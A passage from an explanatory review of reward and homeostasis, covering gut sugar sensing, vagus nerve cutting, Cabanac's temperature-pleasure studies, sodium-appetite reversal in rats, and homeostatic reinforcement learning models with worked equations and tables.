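Zhang and colleagues then swapped the pairings. In the group with the stronger solutions, preference for the flavour now paired with glucose rose from 8% to 78% over six sessions. They also infused glucose or MDG into the vein that carries blood from the intestine to the liver. Glucose raised dopamine in the upper and lower parts of the striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens, but MDG did not.

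Each condition involved only five or six mice, but the difference at the higher concentration is large. The two studies are compatible. Activating the transporter may be enough to make a drink more rewarding than one that has no effect on the gut, and glucose that the body can use may add a stronger signal. If so, the body assesses sugar at least three times, on the tongue, in the intestine and somewhere beyond it, and the later assessments depend more closely on what the sugar does for the animal. The failure of fructose shows that even these later assessments do not measure energy in general.

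### Cutting the vagus nerve

Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026), in *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, found that cutting the vagus nerve, the gut's main nerve, affects much more than food rewards. They cut it below the diaphragm in one group of mice and gave another group a sham operation. If the gut signaled only about nutrients, the cut should have affected only food rewards.

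Both groups ate similar amounts when they could choose freely between ordinary food, fatty food, and food that was both fatty and sugary. They pressed a lever about equally often when each press earned food. But when food required five presses, or the number required kept rising, the mice with cut nerves gave up sooner. They also showed a weaker preference for a compartment where they had previously eaten fatty food. The operation may have reduced the mice's willingness to work for food more than their pleasure in it, though Onimus and colleagues did not report facial reactions that would test this directly.

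Surprisingly, cutting the nerve also affected rewards that have nothing to do with eating. Ordinary mice came to prefer a compartment where they had used a running wheel, but mice with cut nerves did not, although they had run just as much. The mice with cut nerves also did not come to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Cutting the nerve weakened the effect of amphetamine at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, but not at 2.

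Nutrients don't explain why a wheel or a drug would be less rewarding after the vagus nerve is cut. Onimus and colleagues propose that constant activity in this nerve helps keep the dopamine system responsive. In their recordings, mice with cut nerves lacked the early rise in dopamine that normally comes just before eating. If they are right, the nerve carries signals about particular foods and also affects how strongly the brain responds to rewards in general. The body would then influence reward even when there is no bodily need to meet.

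Experiments that cut the vagus nerve are hard to interpret, because cutting it disrupts the brain's control of the gut as well as the gut's signals to the brain. Their results have also been inconsistent. Berthoud and colleagues review older studies in which animals with a cut vagus nerve still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. The older methods could not target particular fibres, and other routes, such as the spinal nerves and the blood, may have carried the signal instead. Tan and colleagues provide stronger evidence on sugar, because they silenced only the neurons that sugar had activated.

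### The same warmth, pleasant or unpleasant

All these experiments change what enters the body. With temperature, it is easier to keep the stimulus the same and change the body's internal state instead. Around 1970, the physiologist Michel Cabanac had volunteers sit in a bath that lowered or raised their core temperature, then dip a hand into water at various temperatures and rate how it felt. He found that the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the body's internal state, and in 1971 he introduced the word "alliesthesia" for this effect.

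Cabanac (1991), in *Pleasure*, summarises the pattern:

| Core temperature | Moderate warmth on the skin | Cold on the skin |
|---|---|---|
| Below normal | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| Normal | Close to indifferent | Close to indifferent |
| Above normal | Unpleasant | Pleasant |

Strong pleasure occurred only while a stimulus was helping to return the body to normal, and it faded once the body got there (middle row). When volunteers chose the skin temperature they found most pleasant, equations based on their body temperature predicted the choice, and these were practically the same as the equations for shivering and sweating. People's preferences therefore closely matched their bodies' automatic regulation of temperature.

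But the volunteers felt pleasure before their bodies had recovered. Briefly putting a hand in warm water barely changes the temperature of the chest and brain, yet a chilled person enjoys it immediately. The pleasure therefore comes from the skin, but whether a sensation is pleasant depends on how core temperature compares with the setpoint, not with any fixed temperature. Cabanac (1979), in *Sensory pleasure*, holds that the nervous system uses the setpoint to determine whether a stimulus is useful. Fever, for example, raises the setpoint, so somebody with a temperature of 38.5°C may shiver and welcome a blanket that an equally hot runner would find unbearable.

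Cabanac could measure pleasure separately from behaviour because he asked people how things felt. In one experiment with Jacques LeBlanc, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber. They rated the temperature and the effort separately at 25 combinations of slope (from level to 24%) and air temperature (from 5 to 25°C). On other days the researchers fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose cool air when the slope was steep, mild air when it was level, and steep slopes when the air was cold.

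The sum of the two ratings predicted these choices well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone walking on the level in cold air rates the temperature −3 and the effort 0. Walking up a slope warms her, and her ratings change to −1 for temperature and −1 for effort. The total improves from −3 to −2, so she should choose to climb. The match between ratings and choices supports Cabanac's idea that pleasure is a common currency in which the brain compares different needs. It shows less about how the brain produces pleasure, because the ratings record only the result of the brain's assessment.

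Animals can't give ratings, but they will work for warmth. In 1961 Bernard Weiss and Victor Laties described rats in a cold chamber that pressed a lever to switch on a heat lamp. Three years later Evelyn Satinoff cooled a small area at the front of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that helps regulate body temperature. Her rats pressed for heat even though the air around them was not cold. Cooling that area was therefore enough to make heat rewarding.

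The same area also controls reflexes such as shivering, but the two functions are partly separate. In 1970 Satinoff and Joel Rutstein found that rats with damage there could not keep warm in the cold by reflex but could still do so by pressing a lever for heat. Other parts of the brain must be able to detect the need and make warmth rewarding. Researchers have not traced this signal from the skin to a teaching signal in as much detail as they have for sugar.

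*Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* (1991) describes rats that began to eat when experimenters cooled the hypothalamus, but their facial reactions to tastes stayed the same, even in the rats that ate. Cooling seems to have made them want food without making it taste better. Hunger can do both, as the facial reactions of food-deprived rats showed. A bodily signal may therefore act on wanting, on liking or on both.

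### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

Cabanac's volunteers had all been cold before, so they might have learned that warmth helps. Salt lets researchers test an animal in a bodily state it has never experienced. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, while animals in the wild often run short of it. Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but a rat that lacks sodium finds it attractive.

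In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats that had normal sodium levels. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube put a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

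After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third, so the injections had not simply made them more active. In more than 80% of the rats, the salt lever alone now produced the facial reactions that normally go with pleasant tastes.

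The basic temporal-difference rule cannot produce this reversal, because it stores the lever's value as a single number and changes it only through experience. Suppose training has given the lever a value of −1, the learning rate is 0.5, and salt is now worth +1. The first taste of salt after the lever would produce an error of 1 − (−1) = 2, which would raise the lever's value to 0. A second would raise it to 0.5. The lever would become attractive only after two tastings, whereas the rats needed none.

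An animal could do this if it remembered that the lever meant salt, not just that the lever was bad. It could then reassess the expected salt based on its body's current state. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Frederick Toates similarly suggested in the 1980s that the body's current state affects how attractive a learned cue is, just as it affects how attractive the food or warmth itself is.

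Memory explains how the rats connected the lever with salt, but not why salt had become good. They had never been short of sodium and had always found a solution this strong disgusting. The critic must already have been set to rate salt highly in a body that lacks sodium, and evolution is by far the most likely source of that setting. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that animals inherit a reward function in which the value of a taste depends on the state of the body, like the thirst penalty in the simulations of evolving reward functions.

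The reversal also occurs with cues other than levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes older experiments in which rats learned to associate a bitter or sour flavour with salt. When they later lacked sodium, they sought out the flavour by itself, although they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped their rats treat a metal lever as attractive. They also found that the effect depended on the continuing need. Once the rats' sodium balance was restored, the salt lever became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

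Need did not act alone here either. When the rats lacked sodium, they went to a particular lever because they had learned what it predicted, and rats normally recognise salt by its taste. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) notes that interfering with either the taste or the bodily signal weakens the appetite for salt. How the brain combines the two is less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's sodium balance, which suggests that they receive a signal combining taste and need. But blocking dopamine's effects in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the appetite for salt. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) cites other work in which stimulating dopamine neurons made sodium-depleted mice take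 less salt, the opposite of what one might expect if dopamine simply made salt more attractive.

### Liking as an early estimate

The experiments don't explain why an animal should assess food twice, quickly with the mouth and slowly with the gut. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), Peter Dayan, who helped to develop the prediction-error theory of dopamine, suggests that a food's benefit is what ultimately matters, but digestion takes so long to reveal it that an animal would struggle to learn which of its actions had been responsible. In his account, liking provides an immediate estimate of the benefit, which later signals from the body confirm or cancel.

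The mathematics comes from a technique that engineers use to speed up learning, called potential-based shaping. It adds a term to the prediction error:

$$\delta = r + [\phi(\text{next}) - \phi(\text{current})] + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{current})$$

Here φ (phi) is an estimate of how good each situation will turn out to be, *r* is the signal from the gut, and there is no discounting. In Dayan's proposal, liking corresponds to a change in φ. A sweet taste raises φ from 0 to 1, which immediately produces a positive error. When the gut signal arrives, φ drops back to 0, which subtracts 1. If the food was nourishing, *r* is 1 and cancels the subtraction. If it was saccharin, *r* is 0 and the error is −1. Because everything φ adds is later subtracted, φ can change how fast an animal learns but not what it finally learns.

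In a small example, an animal repeatedly drinks from a bottle, tastes the contents and later digests them. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the bottle changes as follows:

| Drinks so far | Sweet and nourishing | Sweet, no nourishment | Nourishing, not sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0 | 1 |

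The animal learns that the second bottle's taste leads to disappointment, and this gradually lowers the value it gives the bottle. Dayan simulated a similar set of three flavours and found the same pattern. The very sweet flavour without nourishment quickly became attractive and then lost its value. The nourishing one without sweetness took longer but ended up with the highest value, because he had made it the most nourishing. He knew of no experiment that had tested this combination. He compares liking to a loan, which helps as long as the processes associated with wanting repay it in time.

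The proposal fits Tan and colleagues' mice well. They drank sugar and sweetener equally at first, as expected if taste provides the first estimate, and came to prefer sugar when the effects in the gut differed. Mice with the relevant brainstem neurons silenced did not make this change. The proposal also explains why water in the stomach might satisfy a thirsty bird without teaching it which key to peck, because the bird received no early estimate during the delay between the peck and the water's effects.

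Saccharin is harder to explain. If the gut's signal eventually cancels the estimate, an animal with enough experience should become indifferent to a sweetener that brings no benefit. Mice that abandon sweetener for sugar do not prove that this has happened, since they may simply prefer the sugar. Many people go on enjoying diet drinks for decades. One possible reason is that the body often can't tell which food caused the signal. Dayan cites experiments in which animals confused the effects of nourishing and non-nourishing pellets given less than two minutes apart. When somebody has a diet drink with lunch, the gut can't separate the drink's effects from the food's.

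A second difficulty is that the estimate should last until signals arrive from the gut, and Dayan doubts that the brain can keep the taste of a particular mouthful in mind for that long. When he simulated an estimate that faded too early, the value of the food rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered, so the estimate still helped, but less smoothly. A third difficulty is that good nutrition alters liking much less than it alters wanting. If liking were simply a provisional estimate, we might expect later signals from the body to revise it, so that nourishing foods came to taste better. Sickness does change liking, since a single bout of nausea can make a food taste disgusting. With good nutrition, though, the estimate seems to stay largely as it was, while the animal learns separately how much to trust it.

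The evidence on dopamine is also mixed. In one experiment that Dayan reviews, sugar and a calorie-free sweetener released the same amount of dopamine in the lower part of the striatum, and only the upper part responded to the difference in nutritional value. That would fit a system with separate signals for the estimate and the benefit. But another group traced the nutritional signal to dopamine neurons that connect mainly to the lower part.

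Even if Dayan is wrong about the details, the experiments rule out both simple theories. If reward depended only on the sensation, the sodium-depleted rats would have avoided the salt lever, and warm water would have felt equally pleasant to a chilled volunteer and an overheated one. If reward came only when a need was met, saccharin would not be rewarding, and a cold person would not enjoy warm water on one hand before the rest of the body had warmed up. The reward signal seems to depend on what a sensation usually means for a body in its current condition.

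Sensation and need are also not sharply distinct, because the brain detects low sodium through hormones, a chill through temperature-sensitive neurons, and sugar through a transporter that also carries MDG. The critic still has to mark these signals as good or bad.

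## Can reward be defined as movement towards a bodily setpoint?

The critic has to turn signals about low sodium, a chill or sugar in the gut into a reward signal. According to a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning, it always uses the same rule: an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to the state it needs to be in. Homeostasis is the body's ability to keep conditions such as temperature and water content within narrow limits. If the theory is right, evolution had to supply setpoints and a way for the brain to measure how far the body is from them, but not a separate reward for every useful substance.

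### Hull's drive reduction

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, published the best-known early version of this idea in 1943. He distinguished a need, such as a lack of nourishment, from the drive it produces, such as hunger, and proposed that animals learn to repeat actions that reduce a drive. According to *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university textbook chapter, Hull chose the drive rather than the need because he thought that reinforcement had to follow an action closely. Nutrients take a long time to reach the body's cells, but hunger can fade soon after an animal starts eating.

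Hull (1949), in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, attributed learning to a fall in "the receptor discharge characteristic of a need", meaning sensations such as the contractions of an empty stomach. This could explain why rats will work for saccharin, which contains no energy. According to the textbook chapter, saccharin solution could reduce these sensations by filling the stomach. But plain water would fill the stomach too, so Hull's account doesn't explain why a hungry rat should prefer the saccharin.

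Psychologists of the time usually thought of a drive as unpleasant. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how this made reward a form of relief, with no positive pleasure of its own. Hull's theory also had trouble explaining why animals prepare for future needs. They eat before they run short of energy and shiver at a signal that cold is coming, so they sometimes move away from a comfortable state when there is no drive to reduce.

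### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin turned drive reduction into a reward function that a learning system can use. They describe the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The internal state *H* is where the body is now, and the setpoint *H*\* is where it should be. The drive *D* is the distance between them:

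$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the present level of one variable and *h*<sub>i</sub>\* is its desired level. The exponents *n* and *m* determine how the separate deviations combine. If an outcome changes the internal state by an amount *K*, the reward signal is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that the drive is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance if both exponents are 2. The 2014 paper says that exponents of 1 give this distance, but they add up the deficits, which gives the same result only when there is a single need.

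Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The reward for eating or drinking then depends on how much shorter the distance becomes:

| Outcome | Remaining deficits (food, water) | New drive | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of water | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| One unit of food | 2, 4 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| One unit of each | 2, 3 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
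| Two units of food | 1, 4 | 4.12 | 0.88 |

Water is more rewarding than food because the animal has a larger deficit of water. A mixed meal is also more rewarding than two units of food, so the animal has a reason to balance its diet even without an explicit rule to do so.

If the animal keeps drinking without eating, successive units of water give rewards of 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. A fifth unit gives −0.16 because it takes the animal past the setpoint. These rewards differ only because the animal's internal state changes as it drinks.

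Hunger also makes water less rewarding in this example. An animal that lacked only water would earn a reward of 1 for each of the first four units of water. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in a similar way in real animals. For example, calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Straight-line distance works less well for a single need, because the first sip and the last would be equally rewarding. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin make *n* larger than *m*, and both larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit. An animal 4 units short of water then has a drive of 16, and drinking those units one at a time gives rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1.

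It also becomes averse to risk. Two certain units give a reward of 12, but an even chance of four units or none gives only 8 on average. In a simulation, an agent learned to prefer a compartment that supplied energy steadily over one that supplied the same average amount erratically. One equation can therefore produce several familiar patterns of behaviour, but the theorists chose its exponents partly to obtain those patterns, so the match isn't strong independent evidence for the equation.

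The shape of the drive leads to a testable prediction. An animal that cannot store or leave surplus food should prefer a medium-sized meal to a very large one. Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, and the animal is 2 units short. Eating one unit gives a reward of 3 and eating two gives 4, but eating three gives only 3 and eating four gives nothing. Some earlier models instead multiplied the size of an outcome by the animal's level of deprivation, so a larger meal was always more rewarding.

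The equation also penalizes a surplus as much as a shortage. That is reasonable for temperature, but an animal that has eaten slightly too much doesn't usually work to become hungry again. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers a version in which only shortages count. It also shows that Keramati and Gutkin's reward signal follows from a more general method for turning goals about accumulated quantities into reinforcement learning problems.

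### Does seeking reward keep the body stable?

An animal that maximised this reward signal over time would also keep its body as close as possible to the setpoint, provided that it discounted future rewards. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in a few lines. Let the drive at successive moments be *D*<sub>0</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on, until it reaches 0 at the setpoint. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward is

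$$R = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. *D*<sub>1</sub>, for example, is subtracted once in full and then added back at a discount, which leaves −(1 − γ)*D*<sub>1</sub>. Collecting the terms gives

$$R = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The second bracket is the discounted sum of the animal's deviations from its setpoint. The animal can't change its starting drive, *D*<sub>0</sub>, and 1 − γ is positive, so any course of action that maximizes the total reward also minimizes this sum.

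Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term disappears. All the intermediate drives cancel, so the total reward is just the starting drive minus the final drive. It no longer matters what happens in between:

| Course of action | Drive over time | Reward signals | Total if γ = 0.9 | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recovery | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 4.80 | 5 |
| Recovery after getting worse | 5, 8, 3, 0 | −3, 5, 3 | 3.93 | 5 |

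An animal that didn't discount would be indifferent between the two courses, even if a drive of 8 brought it close to death. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future. But the problem arises only because they define reward as a change in drive. If the critic instead gave a penalty equal to the current drive at every step, the two courses would total −2 and −11, and even an animal that didn't discount would choose the direct one. The proof therefore shows that their reward function needs discounting, not that discounting evolved for this purpose.

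Yoshida and colleagues mention a link with reward shaping, the technique behind Dayan's account of liking as an early estimate. Without discounting, drive reduction has the same form as Dayan's temporary addition, with φ equal to −*D*, so it can't by itself give the animal a reason to prefer one route to another. Discounting leaves a small penalty for remaining away from the setpoint, and this penalty makes the animal recover promptly.

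The proof concerns the best possible behaviour and doesn't guarantee that an animal will survive long enough to learn it. To see how dangerous learning might be, Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that didn't know which states were harmful. It began 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit in either direction at each step. Each step away from the setpoint brought a punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat it, and in a million trials the agent never strayed more than 40 units. Among 100,000 other simulated agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This kind of learning might explain how animals avoid extreme hunger without ever experiencing it. But it depends on the danger increasing in small steps, so it can't replace an innate fear of predators or cliffs.

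Later work removed some of the simplifications. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) extends the proof to continuous time, where reward is the rate at which the drive falls. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, object that an inactive agent's internal state stays fixed in the original framework, whereas a resting animal still uses energy and loses water. The internal state of their simulated agent therefore drifts even when the agent does nothing. The agent also gets tired and has to fit sleep around trips to two different resources.

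### Preparing for a chill

Because a learner takes future rewards into account, it can accept a small deviation now to prevent a larger one later. Hull's theory couldn't easily explain this behaviour, but rats clearly show it when given alcohol, which lowers their body temperature. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham reported an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

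In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. The alcohol followed an hour later in either case. The agent's reward was the discounted sum of the changes in its drive over the next 24 hours, with nothing extra for warming up. On average across 500 simulated agents, the choice to warm up became steadily more common and the fall in temperature became smaller. When the simulation then omitted the alcohol, the agents overheated, as the rats had.

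A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the drive is the square of body temperature's deviation from its setpoint in degrees, that alcohol lowers the temperature by 2 degrees for an hour, and that warming up raises it by 1 degree both in that hour and the hour before.

| Response to the cue | Drive at the cue | Hour before alcohol | Hour after alcohol | Recovered | Total reward if γ = 0.9 |
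|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Warm up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

Warming up is unpleasant at first but better overall. The simulation shows that a learner can discover when to produce extra heat, but it doesn't explain how a rat's body produces it, since the programmers built in that response. The theory also predicts that animals should learn voluntary preparations, such as pressing a lever for heat when a tone signals that cold is coming. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this with a rival theory, predictive homeostasis, in which such preparations are only reflexes.

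The same reasoning allows for temporary moves away from a setpoint. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, which disturbs the immune system. Raising body temperature takes the animal further from its setpoint, but it helps to clear the infection and so reduces the total deviation in the long run.

### Reward before digestion

Because digestion is slow, Keramati and Gutkin base the reward on an estimate, *K̂*, of what the food will do:

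$$r = D(H) - D(H + \hat{K})$$

The estimate comes from the food's taste and other sensory properties, and it can be innate or learned. The internal state still changes by the true amount, *K*.

Saccharin's expected and actual effects on the body differ. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of energy, and a sweet taste leads it to expect 1 unit. If distance from the setpoint is measured in a straight line, a sip of saccharin gives a reward of 1, the same as a sip of sugar water. But the true *K* is 0, so the rat is still 3 units short and the next sip is just as rewarding. The theory thus explains why saccharin attracts hungry rats and why it doesn't satisfy them.

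The thirsty birds that would not peck a key for water delivered straight to the stomach fit the same equations. In a simulation, the agent's estimate of the water from that key stayed at 0 because it never tasted any. When half of each delivery went to the mouth and half to the stomach, the estimate settled at half the true amount, so the agent pecked more slowly but stopped at the same total as before. Birds should therefore reach that total sooner when more of the water goes through the mouth, which researchers could test.

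But an estimate from the mouth alone can't explain why mice that don't taste sweetness learn to prefer sugar, or why hungry rats learn to seek milk that goes straight to the stomach. For those animals, *K̂* would be close to 0, and so would the reward. The estimate therefore has to include information from the gut.

That extension is reasonable, but it complicates the theory. If the taste of sugar has already produced a reward for 1 unit of energy, a gut signal that also indicates 1 unit must add nothing, or the animal will count the same sugar twice. If the gut signal indicates 1.5 units, it should add a reward only for the extra half. The 2014 model has a single estimate and no such correction, whereas Dayan's proposal was designed to provide one.

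The proof that maximising reward keeps the body stable holds only if the estimate *K̂* is right on average. Animals that regularly encounter foods with misleading tastes can maximise reward and still harm themselves.

### Brain stimulation and second helpings

Some of the most damaging evidence against Hull came from rats that worked for electrical stimulation of their own brains. James Olds found the effect by accident in the early 1950s, as he recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. He had put a fine wire into a rat's brain and switched on the current each time the animal entered a particular corner. The rat kept coming back. He and Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and when the wire was in certain parts of the brain, they pressed it more than twice a second.

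No bodily need seemed to be involved. Rats ran straight to the place where they received the current even 24 hours after the last stimulation, which counts against the suggestion that each stimulation left something like an itch for the next one to relieve. To get the current, they also put up with four times as much electric shock to the feet as hungry rats would accept for food. When Olds gave rats 45 minutes a day in which they could either eat or stimulate themselves, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if he had not intervened.

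These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only drive reduction can reinforce an action. They are less of a problem for homeostatic reinforcement learning, which separates the calculation of reward from the signal that carries the result. An electrode could produce that signal, or something similar, without changing the animal's internal state or its estimate of what a meal provides. This explanation would normally seem ad hoc, but it is plausible here because Olds had put an electrode into the circuit.

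Overeating is a more serious difficulty because no one has interfered with the brain. On the basic equation, a person who has reached the setpoint should find dessert unpleasant. Keramati and Gutkin suggest adding a bonus, *T*, for very palatable food, which doesn't depend on need:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K) + T$$

Suppose the drive is the square of the deviation, each mouthful supplies 1 unit and *T* is 2. At the setpoint, another mouthful raises the drive from 0 to 1 but gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, so the person eats it. The next one would raise the drive from 1 to 4 and give a reward of −3 + 2 = −1, so the person stops. In a simulation, agents that began 50 units below the setpoint ate ordinary food until they reached it, but ate past it when the food was palatable and had the same energy content.

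With a squared drive, adding *T* is mathematically the same as raising the setpoint by *T*/2*K*, which is 1 unit in this example, or leaving the setpoint alone and making the brain underestimate the body's reserves by 1 unit. Someone who measured only how much an animal ate couldn't tell these explanations apart. If *T* really is separate from need, then even under this theory, part of the reward for food isn't drive reduction and must come from something else, perhaps the inherited wiring for taste.

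### Is hunger a discomfort or an amplifier?

The hypothalamus contains a small group of cells, called AgRP neurons, that seem to be a physical counterpart of the drive for food. Their activity rises gradually as an animal goes without food. Stimulating them makes the animal search for food and eat intensely, and silencing them can make it starve. But as *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains, their activity falls within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite, and stays low throughout the meal.

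This fits poorly with the idea that animals eat to relieve the discomfort these cells produce, because the relief comes before the animal eats. The fall in activity could be a forecast of the coming meal, much like *K̂*, but a forecast doesn't explain why the animal goes on to eat. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023) reports evidence that a sudden fall can also affect learning.

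*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* suggests that the neurons have a lasting effect that makes food more attractive. Researchers stimulated the neurons in mice, stopped, and then gave the mice food. The mice came to prefer the flavour they ate after the stimulation, and a single session made them overeat it later. Studies may disagree partly because they tested the neurons under different conditions. *Obesity*, a review of the biology of body weight, cites one group's evidence that activating the neurons is rewarding when food is available and another's that it is unpleasant when there is none.

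In October 2026, *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reported that activating these neurons strengthened dopamine's teaching signal in response to food. Activation didn't raise dopamine by itself, and it didn't change the dopamine response to a drug reward or to an object that wasn't food. The stronger response to food fits the equation for drive reduction, in which a larger deficit makes the same meal more rewarding. The unchanged response to the drug is harder to interpret. When there are several needs, the equation predicts that hunger makes outcomes that meet other needs less rewarding, but a drug may not meet a bodily need at all. The equation doesn't require hunger to feel bad, so it could still hold even if Hull's view of reward as relief is wrong.

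### A test with salt and dopamine

Salt provides a more demanding test, because a strong solution changes from disgusting to attractive when a rat lacks sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a model in which the only need is for sodium. Its estimate of what a taste will do for the body changes with experience:

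$$\hat{K} \leftarrow \hat{K} + \varepsilon\,(K - \hat{K})$$

The learning rate, ε, sets how quickly the estimate approaches the true value. The estimate starts above 0, because even the first taste of salt makes a sodium-depleted rat release dopamine.

The researchers first fitted the model to the rats' behaviour. In a ten-minute test, rats short of sodium strongly preferred ordinary salt (sodium chloride) to potassium chloride. They drank lithium chloride as readily as ordinary salt, probably because both activate the same taste fibres, although lithium doesn't relieve a sodium deficit. The researchers then compared the model's reward prediction errors with dopamine recordings from other experiments.

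The model matched the dopamine data well in several respects. Sodium and lithium produced positive errors in the model and released dopamine in depleted rats, while potassium did neither. Over ten infusions of salt, both the model's error and the dopamine response in five rats were smaller for the last five infusions than for the first five. The model's error fell because the deficit was shrinking and the reward was becoming more predictable.

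Some of this agreement was built in. The model gave sodium and lithium the same initial estimate, so it had to treat them alike at first. The researchers also rescaled the results to make the model's largest response equal to the rats', so they compared patterns, not absolute sizes. With so few animals, finding no significant difference between model and data is only weak support.

The untested predictions may be more informative. A rat can't tell sodium from lithium by taste, so if it can drink both, its estimate of a drink's value should settle at about half the true value of sodium, because roughly half of its drinks give the full benefit and the rest give none. If it can drink only lithium, it should eventually stop drinking it.

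van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, take up a further set of recordings by Cone and colleagues. Rats learned that a cue predicted salt, either while short of sodium or with normal levels, and then the researchers tested them in one of the two states:

| State during training | State during test | Dopamine response to cue | Dopamine response to salt |
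|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | Depleted | Yes | Little |
| Normal | Depleted | Little | Yes |
| Depleted | Normal | None | None |
| Normal | Normal | None | None |

The ordinary temporal-difference equation predicts the first row in every case, because it takes no account of the body. van Swieten and Bogacz instead multiply both the reward and the prediction by the motivation *m*, which is the difference between the desired and the present level:

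$$\delta = m\,r - m\,V$$

This is a simplified version of drive reduction that works for small outcomes. In the simulation, *m* was 2 for a depleted rat and 0.2 for one close to normal. Changes in *V* were proportional to *m* squared, so the nearly normal rats learned 100 times more slowly. When these rats became depleted, the cue still meant little to them, but the salt itself surprised them, as in the second row.

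However, Robinson and Berridge's rats learned about the salt lever with normal sodium levels and still rushed to it as soon as they became depleted, which is hard to explain with a rule that prevents learning in the normal state. *Reward Bases* (2024) offers a possible explanation. If an animal stores a separate value for each type of reward, it can learn that a lever predicts salt regardless of its present needs, and multiply that value by its current motivation. With a salt value of 1, the lever would be worth −1 when the motivation for salt was −1 and +1 as soon as the motivation became +1, even before the animal tasted salt again. We might also expect such an animal to show a dopamine response to the cue in the second row, which Cone's rats mostly lacked. Perhaps the lever's attraction didn't depend on that response, or differences between the two procedures explain the discrepancy.

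### Simulated animals that balance their diet

Most tests of the theory concern a single need over minutes or hours. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, asked whether an animal simulated according to the theory would also feed realistically over a long period. The animal had to learn to walk on four legs with eight joints. It also had to learn what to eat to regulate two nutrients, which it got from red and blue food. Its reward was the fall in its squared distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting its body.

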